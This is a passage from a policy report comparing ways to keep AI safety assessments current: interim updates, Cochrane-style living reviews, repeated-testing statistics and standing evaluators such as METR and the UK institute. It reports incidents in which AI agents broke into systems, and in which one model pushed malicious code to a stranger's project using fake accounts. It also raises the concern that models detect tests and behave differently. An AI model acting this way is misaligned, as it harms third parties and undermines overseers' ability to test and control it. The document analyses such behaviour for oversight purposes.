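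The most serious case concerns loss of control. In February 2026 the second edition found that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose this risk. In September the UN panel concluded that a real system had combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. Bengio chaired the February assessment and co-chaired the September one, and readers of both would want to know whether the February finding was now wrong.

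The two findings may not conflict, because they rest on different definitions of loss of control. The International AI Safety Report reserves the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and OpenAI's agents did not get that far. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, uses a looser definition that covers any situation in which humans can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. A reader has to compare two documents from two organisations to work this out, and neither organisation is responsible for correcting the other.

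The two bodies aren't very independent of each other either. Besides Bengio, the machine-learning researchers Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir sit on the UN panel and were senior advisers to the 2026 report. If both agreed that a system was safe, governments shouldn't count that as two independent opinions.

Updates would avoid much of this problem if each one listed the baseline's main findings and marked every finding as changed, checked and unchanged, or not examined. This would take more work, because authors would have to look briefly at topics they aren't updating, and it would delay some updates. For a certificate the extra work would be essential, because a government has to know whether the finding it relies on held up against the latest evidence or wasn't examined.

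The UN panel has so far handled the versioning part of this well. It released the September brief as an unedited advance version and promised to post updated versions on the same page, with the earlier ones listed below, so readers will be able to see which version is current.

### Misalignment or bad security?

Critics of the UN panel have mostly objected to how it describes AI, and particularly to how little it blames the companies. Eryk Salvaggio's *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026), published two weeks after the July report, makes this objection by comparing the panel's definition of AI with earlier official ones. In 2019 the OECD defined AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives" and being designed to operate with some autonomy. The panel's definition describes systems that perceive, learn and act, and mentions neither designers nor objectives.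 Salvaggio fears that policies built on this definition will overlook the people who make the systems, though the panel does name design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of one group of harms.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) criticise the September brief more sharply in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, arguing that OpenAI's agents did what their developers had built them to do. They write that harmful shortcuts are the logical result when developers give a system a fixed goal, take away the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforce the rules weakly. They see the incident as an ordinary failure of security and oversight, for which the obvious remedy is to hold the company liable. They also accuse the panel of treating text generated by the agents as evidence of human-like motives, for instance by describing agents as willingly risking their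 own reward for the benefit of the group.

The panel had already answered part of this in its brief, which explains that words such as "goal" and "try" are shorthand for observable behaviour that follows from companies' choices about training, testing and deployment. Tucker and colleagues quote this passage but think the panel later forgets it, and the wording about willing agents suggests they have a point. The panel also accepted that the immediate lesson was that someone had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but it was more concerned about the failure of training, because agents that understand their safeguards may learn to plan around them. It called civil lawsuits an established remedy but thought it hard to say what counts as reasonable care with advanced AI, or who would pay for losses too large for one firm.

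The two sides disagree more about what to do next than about what happened. A system that takes harmful shortcuts towards a fixed goal is roughly what the panel means by a misaligned one, and a badly secured environment is one of the three conditions it listed. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but it doesn't show whether a given training method produces misaligned agents.

The choice of explanation matters a great deal for a certificate, however. If bad security caused the incident, a certificate for a similar system could survive once the company fixed its network, but if the training method caused it, every certificate for systems trained the same way would be in doubt. The panel had to choose its emphasis within weeks, and outsiders such as Tucker and colleagues could object only after it published.

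A full IPCC-style expert review would have brought in such objections earlier, but its eight weeks would have delayed the brief to mid-November. A public comment period of three weeks might have been long enough to catch both Salvaggio's article and the one by Tucker and colleagues, since each appeared 15 days after the text it criticised. The brief would then have come out around 12 October, too late for the leaders' meeting in New York but within about three and a half months of the breach.

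## Option two: rolling assessments revised as evidence arrives

Readers of an interim update learn nothing about the findings it leaves out. A rolling assessment avoids this because its authors continuously search for new evidence and revise any finding in the report that it changes. Medical researchers call this a living review. It suits decisions that people make repeatedly, such as which drug to give a patient. But governments might lift a prohibition on superintelligence only once, and a panel that reconsiders the question every month has more chances to get it wrong.

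### How a living review works

Cochrane is an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews, which collect all the research on a medical question by a method fixed in advance. These reviews often take more than a year to complete, and authors rarely update them. Cochrane's handbook cites a study of 100 reviews in which the median review needed an update after five and a half years, but 23% were out of date within two years and 7% were already out of date when they were published.

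Cochrane (2019) reserves living reviews for questions that meet three conditions: the answer matters to decision-makers, the existing evidence is uncertain, and new studies are likely to change the conclusion. AI safety meets all three.

The review team begins with a protocol that fixes the question, the search method and the grounds for revising the review. They write an ordinary full review as a baseline, then search the main databases every month. If a search finds nothing new, they record its date. If it finds a study that is unlikely to change the conclusions, they tell readers that the study is waiting and include it later. If it finds one that probably will, they warn readers at once and start a full update, which goes through peer review and appears as a new dated version. Where new studies arrive very quickly, the team can update on a fixed schedule instead, as the team for the busiest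 of Cochrane's five pilot reviews did every four months.

The monthly note takes little work and lets readers see whether anyone has looked at the evidence lately. It would have helped readers of the International AI Safety Report, who can't tell why the Key Updates stopped.

The rule for what counts as an important change is the hardest part to write. Cochrane has no agreed numerical threshold, so each team sets its own.

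*Optimizing process and methods for a living systematic review* (Butler, Hartmann-Boyce and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works in a Cochrane review of whether e-cigarettes help people stop smoking. The review team starts a full update when new evidence could change a finding or its certainty, or when it covers a new group of people or a new kind of device. Thirty monthly searches had led to three full updates. The team screens each month's results within a week and aims to publish an update within three months of the search that triggered it. A study that just misses one search could therefore wait about four months to affect the published conclusions. At its latest rate of growth, METR's time horizon would roughly double in that time.

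The e-cigarette review is a useful model for AI assessments because e-cigarettes also keep changing. Many of the early trials tested outdated devices, so the reviewers rated the evidence as less certain. An AI panel could likewise treat tests of an older model as indirect evidence about its successor.

Another of the team's rules would work less well for AI. If decisive evidence turns up while an update is in production, the team stops to include it. This is sensible for e-cigarettes, but AI companies might release an important new model during every three-month production period, in which case the update would never come out.

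Living reviews also need a rule for when to stop. Cochrane allows a living review to end when the answer is reasonably certain, when the question no longer matters or when relevant research stops appearing. A review of delayed antibiotic prescriptions began continual updates in May 2017 and ended them in August 2022 because the evidence had become certain enough. An AI panel could hardly stop on those grounds while companies kept building new systems.

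Many living reviews end without a formal decision to close them. According to Butler and colleagues, more than half have never published an update. Updating a review takes steady, intensive work, and the people who wrote one version may not be available for the next. A panel that promised a rolling assessment of AI would need permanent staff. Without them, the updates would probably stop and leave an ordinary report, even if nobody officially closed it.

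### A recommendation that changed twice

The World Health Organization (WHO) used the same approach for its advice on COVID-19 drugs. The version history in WHO's *Therapeutics and COVID-19* (2025) lists twelve editions between 2 September 2020 and 16 September 2022, about one every ten weeks. The shortest gap was 27 days.

One of the drugs was the antiviral remdesivir. On 15 October 2020, researchers posted the results of a large WHO trial as a preprint, before peer review. *Update to living WHO guideline on drugs for covid-19* (2020) records that WHO advised against remdesivir for hospitalised patients on 20 November, 36 days later. The advice was conditional, meaning WHO thought some well-informed patients might reasonably choose otherwise.

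WHO later changed its advice in two steps. In April 2022 it conditionally recommended remdesivir for people with milder illness who were at the highest risk of hospitalization, according to *Update to living WHO guideline on drugs for covid-19* (2022). In September 2022 it extended the conditional recommendation to patients with severe COVID-19, whom the 2020 advice had covered. The reversal for that group took almost 22 months.

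In that September edition, WHO also reversed its conditional recommendation of two antibody treatments and strongly advised against both. This case is closer to AI. As The BMJ's *WHO strongly advises against antibody treatments for covid-19 patients* explains, laboratory studies suggested that the antibodies were unlikely to work against newer variants such as omicron. The earlier advice may well have been right for the earlier virus. WHO also acted on laboratory evidence without waiting for trials in patients, and an AI panel would often have to act on similarly indirect evidence about a new model.

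These reversals count as successes for the method because doctors could treat the next patient differently. But if a superintelligent system were mistakenly certified as safe, a correction 36 days later might be too late.

Rolling documents can also leave people unsure which version is current. The BMJ, which published the guideline alongside WHO, ended its series with a fourteenth version. *A living WHO guideline on drugs for covid-19 (2020-2023)* sends readers to WHO's website for anything newer, and WHO was still issuing editions in August 2025. A government that relied on an AI certificate would need one official place to check that the certificate was still in force.

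### Whether AI tools could make reviews faster

AI tools already save reviewers a lot of work. *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature* reports a test in which GPT-4o screened titles and abstracts without rejecting any study that the reviewers eventually included. In a simulation, this cut the screening work by 65% to 85%. In another test, two models extracted data from studies and agreed on 87% of the items, and 94% of those answers were correct. When they disagreed, each model criticised the other's answer, but accuracy on those items was still only 76%. Current models would probably do better.

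Faster screening would barely change the e-cigarette timetable, however, because screening takes a week and the full update takes up to three months. The same overview found that automation has so far helped least with synthesis and publishing updates. The labour that automation saves could still matter, because many living reviews never publish a second version.

In *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence* (2026), Buck, Al Khourdajie, Oliver Geden and colleagues examine how AI tools could affect the IPCC. They cite research in which AI agents completed systematic reviews in hours rather than months. But they argue that the IPCC also exists to give governments a shared account of climate change, and that AI could write an excellent summary while undermining the process that makes governments accept it.

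Their paper sets out four scenarios for the years to about 2030, as thought experiments rather than forecasts. In one, AI agents continuously screen the literature and update draft chapters, while human authors mostly check the results. Professionals used to instant answers then begin to see a cycle of five to seven years as obsolete. In another, people still direct the work but trust AI summaries more than human ones. Interest groups use AI to produce their own versions of IPCC reports from the same studies, and use these to contest the official findings.

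The other two scenarios involve distrust. In the first, authors may avoid AI tools for fear of damaging the report's credibility, and struggle to read a growing literature by hand. Researchers in poorer countries may then see restrictions on AI as another barrier, since AI can help them read and write in English. In the second, the public may turn against AI after it has become common in research, and critics could use any trace of it to discredit a report. Line-by-line approval by human delegates might then become one of the IPCC's main selling points.

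Buck and colleagues also think that by the end of the decade the IPCC may have become one of many "living evidence databases" that take in new studies continuously. They see a drawback, because climate negotiators need a stable account that they don't have to argue about at every meeting. Any IPCC policy on AI would need the agreement of all its member governments, which have so far failed to agree even on a timetable.

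An AI safety panel would have an extra problem, because the companies it assesses also make the best tools for reviewing evidence. Using a tool only to search for papers seems harmless if people check samples of what it rejects. Letting a company's model judge whether the evidence shows that such models are safe would be much harder to justify.

### Updating the IPCC's figures every year

Climate scientists already run a rolling assessment of some of the IPCC's figures. *Indicators of Global Climate Change* began in 2023 because the next IPCC report on physical science was still years away. Each year it repeats selected calculations from the sixth assessment, using nearly the same methods and the latest data.

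Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026) published *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, the fourth edition in the series, on 11 June 2026. It has 73 authors and covers twelve sets of indicators, drawing on more than 40 datasets. Its main result is that human activity had warmed the planet by 1.37°C in 2025, compared with 1850–1900, and that this warming was increasing by 0.27°C per decade. Warming will pass 1.5°C in about four years, according to the journal's summary (Earth System Science Data, 2026).

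The temperature data ran to the end of 2025, so they were just over five months old on publication. Data on total greenhouse gas emissions ran only to the end of 2024 and were about 17 months old. That was still more current than the IPCC's own mitigation report, which came out in April 2022 with emissions data up to 2019.

The annual edition saves time by leaving out most of the IPCC's work. Forster and colleagues track emissions, temperature, extremes, rainfall and sea level, but don't attempt the IPCC's much wider assessment of the science, or assess how well societies can adapt or which policies would cut emissions. The edition is a journal article, so no government has to approve it. Forster and colleagues also don't consider fundamentally different approaches from those in the sixth assessment, so if the IPCC had chosen a poor method, the annual figures would repeat the mistake until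 the next full assessment.

Even a measured quantity depends on some judgement. Forster and colleagues put emissions in 2023 at 56.3 billion tonnes using the IPCC's definition, but at 45.7 billion tonnes using countries' own inventories. Most of the gap arises because the inventories count more of the carbon that managed land absorbs. Forster and colleagues don't have to decide again each year which definition to use, because they keep the IPCC's, report the alternatives beside it and add the new data.

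Judgements are harder to update because no fixed procedure turns a new study into a new conclusion. When experts judge whether a risk is acceptable, a new result can change which considerations matter and how much. They have to discuss the result, and some may change their minds about things the study did not cover. Cochrane makes this easier by giving reviewers set reasons to raise or lower their confidence, such as biased studies or conflicting results. Those rules work for a narrow question such as whether a drug reduces deaths, but it would take much longer to agree on similar rules for deciding whether humans can control a superintelligence.

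### What an AI panel could track

AI safety has several quantities that a panel could update monthly.

| Quantity | What would disrupt the series |
|---|---|
| Length of software tasks that models complete (the time horizon) | Models outgrow the tasks |
| Success at breaking into test networks | Models beat the hardest network every time |
| Hours of expert work needed to get past a model's safeguards | Somebody publishes a new method of attack |
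| Share of test runs in which a model breaks its rules | Models recognise the tests and behave differently |
| Number of serious incidents | Companies change what they disclose |

A panel could publish the first three within days of a model's release if the developer gave it access. When it has to replace a test, it should run the old and new versions side by side for a while so that readers can tell a change in the models from a change in the test. Running both isn't always possible, as METR found when it revised its tasks.

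The series would also depend on continued access. Forster and colleagues warn that political and funding decisions threaten the ocean and satellite measurements that some of their indicators rely on. In AI, a company could end a series by refusing to let the panel test its next model.

A bigger difference is that climate scientists have a physical theory that connects their indicators. They can calculate how emissions change the atmosphere, how that affects the planet's energy balance and how much warming follows. AI researchers have no comparable way to get from test results to the probability that a superintelligence would escape human control. The indicators could show governments that danger was growing or that a particular safeguard had failed, but good scores on all of them would not justify a finding of safety.

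Someone would therefore have to make that judgement separately, and would face pressure to make it again with every new set of figures.

### Twelve chances to be wrong

Suppose that a system is unsafe and that each review has a 5% chance of wrongly declaring it safe. If the reviews are independent, the chance of at least one false declaration in *n* reviews is

1 − 0.95^*n*

If each review has an independent 5% chance of wrongly declaring an unsafe system safe, twelve monthly reviews have a 46% chance of making that error at least once. Monthly reviews over six years, the length of an IPCC cycle, would have about a 97% chance, compared with 5% for a single review at the end. If the first declaration of safety lifts the prohibition, one error is enough to lift it, even if every earlier review correctly found the system unsafe.

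Reviews of the same system are not independent, though, because most of the evidence in December was already there in November. Clinical trials have the same problem when researchers look at the results several times before all the patients have finished. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the standard figures for repeatedly testing accumulating data at the 5% level when two treatments are equally good. The table compares these with the figures for independent reviews, and the last column shows how strict each test has to be to keep the overall error at 5%.

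| Number of looks | Chance of a false finding, independent reviews | Chance of a false finding, accumulating data | Level per look that keeps the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 8% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 64% | 25% | 0.75% |
| 100 | 99% | 37% | – |

Twelve looks at accumulating data would give a roughly 20% chance of at least one false positive. That is less than half the figure for twelve independent reviews, but four times the 5% that readers of any one review would assume.

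Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023) illustrate such an error in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* with a simulated trial of two equally good treatments. About 41% of the way through, one treatment had succeeded in 45 of 143 patients and the other in 29, a difference that was significant at the usual 5% level. Stopping then would have led to the false conclusion that one treatment was better. By the end, the gap was still 16 patients, but the groups were much larger and the difference was no longer significant.

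An AI panel's reviews could resemble either column. Monthly reviews of one unchanged system would be like a trial with accumulating data. If the developer submitted a new model each time, the panel would need mostly new tests, and the errors in its reviews would be closer to independent. A third case is a flaw that none of the panel's methods could detect, which every review would miss.

Nobody knows the error rate of a single AI safety review, and it may be higher than 5%. If it were 20%, twelve independent reviews would have a 93% chance of producing at least one false declaration.

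### Spending a fixed error allowance

Clinical researchers now decide before a trial how much total risk of a false finding they will accept, then divide that risk among their looks at the data. Pocock's method uses the same strict threshold at every look. In a lymphoma trial with five looks, 53% of patients on one drug combination had responded by the last look, against 34% on the other. That difference would have been significant at the 5% level in a single test. But with five looks, the threshold for each was about 1.6%, so Pocock called the result interesting but inconclusive.

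Another common method, named after O'Brien and Fleming, requires extremely strong evidence early on, then lowers the requirement to near the ordinary threshold by the end. This seems the better model for AI, since a panel would have the least evidence when it first reviewed a new kind of system.

With newer methods, called alpha-spending, the looks don't have to come on fixed dates. Researchers decide in advance how much of the allowance they can use by the time a given share of the data is in. Ciolino and colleagues describe a Brazilian trial of a procedure for stroke patients, with three early looks and a final one planned. At the first look, with results from 174 of 690 planned patients, the evidence was strong enough to pass the stricter limit, and the researchers stopped the trial. When they later included everyone who had already joined, the estimated benefit hardly changed.

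These trials have a planned end, whereas a prohibition could last for decades. A panel could still keep its total error below a fixed limit, because the chance of at least one false declaration can't exceed the sum of the chances at each review. It might allow a 2.5% chance of error in the first year, 1.25% in the second, and half the previous year's figure each year after that. The total would never pass 5%, however long the reviews continued and whether or not they were independent. But by the sixth year the allowance would be below 0.1%, and even a safe system would need overwhelming evidence to pass.

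In *Living Systematic Reviews*, Simmonds, Salanti and colleagues applied four corrections for repeated testing to 23 trials of a treatment for bleeding ulcers, adding the trials one at a time. Without a correction, the combined result became significant after four trials. Two of the corrections raised that to 10 or 11 trials, and the other two raised it to 16 or 17. The treatment did appear to work, so the corrections would have delayed a correct conclusion.

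If every new model came with a new 5% allowance, a developer could defeat the scheme by submitting a slightly altered system each month until one passed by luck. The allowance should therefore apply to the prohibition as a whole, so that every application uses some of it up. The panel would also have to ration applications, or one company could use up the allowance that others needed.

Some medical statisticians would object to applying these corrections to a living review. Schmid and Chandler report in *Should Cochrane apply error-adjustment methods when conducting repeated meta-analyses?* that an expert panel advised Cochrane against them in most cases. The panel thought that a review should give the best current estimate and its uncertainty, regardless of how many times the evidence had been analysed before. Cochrane's authors don't control when new trials appear, and their readers use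 the same review for many different decisions, whereas a clinical trial usually has one main outcome and a binding decision to stop.

Both views seem right for different parts of an AI assessment. A monthly summary of the evidence has many readers and triggers nothing automatically, so it needs no statistical correction for repeated updates. A certificate answers one question and has a legal effect, so issuing one is much more like deciding to stop a clinical trial. The panel could update its summary as often as it liked and consider certificates only on a few occasions fixed in advance.

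Ciolino and colleagues point out that checking only whether a clinical trial should stop for lack of benefit does not raise the chance of a false positive. Similarly, a panel could check every month for reasons to refuse or suspend a certificate without making a false declaration of safety more likely. These checks would produce more false alarms, which would cause delays.

Publishing every result could cause trouble, though. Pocock recommended some secrecy during a trial, because doctors who see a promising but inconclusive result may behave differently. If a panel announced each month how close a system was to a certificate, its developer could start hiring and buying chips for the day the ban ended, and governments would come under pressure to accept a near miss. In clinical trials, an independent board usually sees the interim results and advises the researchers. An AI panel could handle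 the evidence for a pending certificate the same way, as long as it published any sign of danger immediately.

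## Option three: standing technical committees

A standing technical committee can start work without first being assembled. Its members are appointed, its rules are settled, and it may already have agreed with companies on what it can see. In the sixth IPCC assessment, 39 months passed before one main report's writing team first met. A standing committee could take up a new case the week it arises.

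Recruitment alone can take most of a year. The European Commission invited applications for a 60-member panel on 16 June 2025 (*Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025) and appointed the members 350 days later, on 1 June 2026 (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). At METR's latest doubling time, the time horizon of the leading models would grow about ninefold in 350 days. Governments would lose that time on every report if they recruited a new panel for each one.

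A standing body can still have a gap in membership at the end of each term. The EU panel's members all serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. Unless most of them stay on, the Commission will have to open the next call for applications by about June 2027 to avoid a gap. Staggered terms would make a gap easier to avoid.

The bodies in the table are all permanent but differ in almost everything else.

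| Body | Members | Access | Powers | Speed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | 60 experts, whom the Commission appoints | Can ask the Commission to request company data | Formal alerts to the Commission | No known alert in six months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government staff | Models that companies agree to share | Publishes findings but can't block a release | One week for an incident report |
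| METR | Non-profit staff, six of them working inside Anthropic | Whatever each company agrees to | Publishes findings | One to four months for a review |
| UN radiation committee | Scientists from 31 countries, whom the General Assembly appoints | Data from governments | Reports to the General Assembly | About three years for its Fukushima assessment |

### The EU panel's alerts

The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. According to the Commission, the panel's work includes classifying models and advising on how to evaluate them. Its most unusual power is to issue a "qualified alert", a formal warning of systemic risk. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* describes these alerts as part of the panel's role in enforcing the Act.

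Under the AI Act, the panel can send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission may then investigate, but doesn't have to. Suspicion is a low standard of evidence, which is appropriate for a warning. The panel has no equivalent power to declare a model safe.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on these alerts from August 2025 until it gained full investigative powers a year later. But for ten of those twelve months, the Commission had no panel to send them.

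By early December 2026 the panel did not appear to have issued any alerts, though the Commission could have received one without announcing it. At least two incidents in the panel's first two months might have warranted an alert. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, and later that month an Anthropic model attacked a stranger's software project during a British test. Without an alert to study, nobody can say how quickly the panel works or how the Commission would respond.

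### The UK institute's July test

The UK AI Security Institute tests new models repeatedly, so it doesn't have to build a team and a set of tests for each one. Its December results on breaking into company networks covered a model OpenAI had introduced the month before.

One of the institute's tests went wrong between 25 and 28 July 2026. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute ran seven models a total of 122 times on simulated networks. In ten of those runs, models took a total of 19 actions on the real internet that were outside the scope of the test. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

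In the most serious case, Mythos 5 wrongly treated a stranger's software project as part of its target. It submitted malicious code to the project, then used fake accounts to press for approval. Another developer warned that the code was malicious, but the model kept trying until its run reached the length limit. Nobody approved the code, and the institute found no real harm.

The institute published an incident report on 4 August, a week after the test. On 23 October, 87 days after the test, it published a detailed analysis of why the models had behaved this way. Anthropic published its own analysis the same day. So a standing tester can report an incident within a week, but may need months to explain it.

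The test itself caused some of the trouble. In some challenges, the instructions prohibited access to the network needed for the intended solution. Mythos 5 tried to attack the prohibited network in seven of the ten runs with those instructions. The institute's December results also involved a setup error. Two published errors in five months suggest that a fast tester needs someone to check its tests before it runs them.

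According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately allowed internet access, which was then standard in its cyber testing but no longer is. The institute was investigating its own test and Anthropic its own model, so an outside review would be useful. XenoSpectrum reports that METR will conduct one.

### METR's verdict on Anthropic's models

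Anthropic publishes reports on the risk that its models cause a catastrophe. The second came out on 14 August 2026 and runs to 186 pages, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The report assesses Anthropic's models as of 15 July. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

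They couldn't rule out misalignment, and they called the report "far from adequate" for doing so confidently. They doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic had acknowledged some of these problems in its *Risk Report* (2026), which lists the possibilities that models have stronger hidden capabilities or recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that dangerous abilities appear suddenly as models grow. METR's doubts matter more for a timetable than its agreement does, because they concern the method, and an assessor using it on the next model would have the same doubts.

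METR's review appeared 97 days after the date it describes. Anthropic took the first 30 days to finish and publish its report, and the review followed 67 days later. The table compares this with other assessments.

| Assessment | Date of the evidence | Published | Delay | Growth of the time horizon at *d* = 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute's incident report | 28 July | 4 August | 7 days | 1.05-fold |
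| METR on sabotage by Opus 4.6 | 11 February | 12 March | 29 days | 1.2-fold |
| METR on four companies | 16 March | 19 May | 64 days | 1.5-fold |
| UK institute's full analysis | 28 July | 23 October | 87 days | 1.7-fold |
| METR on misalignment at Anthropic | 15 July | 20 October | 97 days | 1.8-fold |
| METR on automated research at Anthropic | 15 July | 5 November | 113 days | 2-fold |

All of these delays are shorter than the IPCC's six months from evidence cut-off to publication, but the last is long enough for the time horizon to double. In that case, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anyone who relied on METR for that warning got it almost four months late.

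A permanent evaluator can save time by reusing its own measurements. For its March review, METR (2026) already had time horizons for four Claude models, including Opus 4.6. It had not measured these time horizons specifically for the review.

A standing committee can also assess companies on a regular schedule instead of waiting for product launches. METR's 2026 pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, examined AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a fixed one-month window. In its June 2026 progress report, METR argued that periodic company-wide assessments of this kind look much more promising than assessing a single model at its public release. This seems right for misalignment, because a dangerous model could do harm inside the company before its release. On 15 July, Anthropic was using its most capable model only internally.

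### The radiation committee

The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation is an example of a permanent body that has government backing without line-by-line government approval of its reports. As Pouget and colleagues explain, governments commission the reports, supply data and review the drafts, but do not approve them. The committee reports directly to the General Assembly, which acknowledges its reports in resolutions.

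This is a useful compromise between the IPCC and a fully independent panel. Governments can correct mistakes, but none of them can hold up publication by rejecting a sentence. But a government that votes to acknowledge a report hasn't accepted each finding in it, so a safety certificate issued this way would have less political weight than an IPCC summary.

Pouget and colleagues think the model would suit AI less well. Radiation science is fairly stable, and the committee avoids safety standards and the economic benefits of nuclear technology. An AI committee that issued certificates would have to address both subjects, and companies and governments would have a great deal of money at stake in its decisions.

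The committee is not always fast, either. In May 2011, two months after the Fukushima nuclear accident, it decided to assess the accident, but it didn't publish the full assessment until April 2014. The work started quickly because the members were already in place, but they still had to collect the data and agree on what it meant.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on substances that damage the ozone layer, has a technical panel that reports on progress every year and contributes to a full assessment every four years. In between, the panel answers specific questions from the treaty's members.

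### Capture by the companies

A permanent assessor gets to know the companies it assesses, which helps it work quickly but can make it too friendly with them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under the independence rules for accountants.

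Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisor.

Outsiders would have reason to worry about capture if an evaluator kept criticising a company's evidence but always accepted the company's conclusions. METR's record looks a little like this. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's staff survey was too weak to show that the risk from automated research was very low, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion. In October it again accepted the conclusion but not the evidence for it.

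There is an innocent explanation, though. In May, METR had other evidence, including its own tests, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. In November, it also told the public that Anthropic might have crossed a warning threshold, which a captured evaluator would have had good reason not to disclose. Gyges is more convincing on METR's lack of authority than in suggesting that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight.

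METR and Anthropic have tried several remedies. In March, METR (2026) published separate reviews of two versions of an Anthropic report and set out the differences, so readers could see what had changed after the first review. It did the same in May. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. These rules address financial ties better than friendships. Rotating staff between companies might help with the latter, but each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

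Anthropic also included a review by Claude in its August report. Whatever its merits, that can't count as an independent opinion about Claude.

### Narrow membership

A small permanent body also tends to hear from the same people. This can be a problem when apparently separate assessments rely on the same few experts and tests, as they already do to some extent in AI. METR, for example, reviews Anthropic's reports, works with the UK institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. If all these organizations accepted a faulty test, their agreement would make the result look stronger than it was.

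National representation is another problem. In 2024, Pouget and colleagues considered an international network of AI safety institutes as the host for an annual report, but rated it weak on global inclusiveness because its members were a small group of mostly wealthy, friendly countries. The UK institute still answers to only one government, so a Chinese official would have little reason to accept its word that an American model was safe.

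The Commission has tried to avoid a narrow panel by choosing 60 people with experience in frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and the effects of AI on society. The UN's scientific panel relies on its nationality limit to do the same. Anthropic is working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

A larger committee brings in more views but takes longer to agree. A body could have a small team run the tests and a larger group decide what the results mean, as long as the larger group could see the results.

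### Access on the company's terms

METR's October review relied on a single document, the internal version of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. An assessor still can't set a timetable that depends on a company choosing not to use such powers.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), but it can still require the team to remove some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

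Anthropic used that power heavily on METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at the company. It told METR it was protecting confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. The October review was based on much less evidence, but Anthropic removed nothing from it.

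Heavy redaction is therefore one sign of an access problem. Others are reviews based only on documents the company wrote and delayed access to its newest model. Even complete access wouldn't reveal a failure that the company hasn't noticed. In August, Anthropic disclosed that one of its safeguards had a gap that no one there found for eleven months, and the company raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

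A legal right to information would be a stronger remedy than an agreement. The Commission has had full investigative powers over general-purpose models since August 2026, and the panel can ask it to use them. It is less clear how far those powers extend to a model that a company uses only internally.

Pouget and colleagues suggest another remedy, a trusted intermediary that collects company data and removes sensitive details before passing it to scientists. METR already does some of this work. Other governments would probably find an international intermediary easier to trust, but companies and their home governments might share less with it.

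According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, told TechCrunch that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

### Tests that cannot show safety

A standing tester can find a dangerous ability quickly, because a model that breaks into a network even once has shown that it can. But the tester may never be able to certify that a model is safe, because a model that behaves well in a test could still behave badly in other situations.

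Suppose a new model takes no improper action in 43 runs, as many as Mythos 5 had in the UK test. If its true rate of misbehaviour is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean record is

(1 − *p*)^43

With *p* at 6.7%, the chance of a clean record is still 5%, so a tester who saw no misbehaviour couldn't confidently rule out a rate of one run in 15. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs, and even that rate might be far too high for a system that could cause a catastrophe.

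The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way outside the test. In the follow-up analyses of the July incident, newer models showed far less of Mythos 5's behaviour. Anthropic suggested that better training may have helped. The UK institute could not rule out that the models were more careful because they detected that they were being tested, and running the same test 30,000 times wouldn't settle this.

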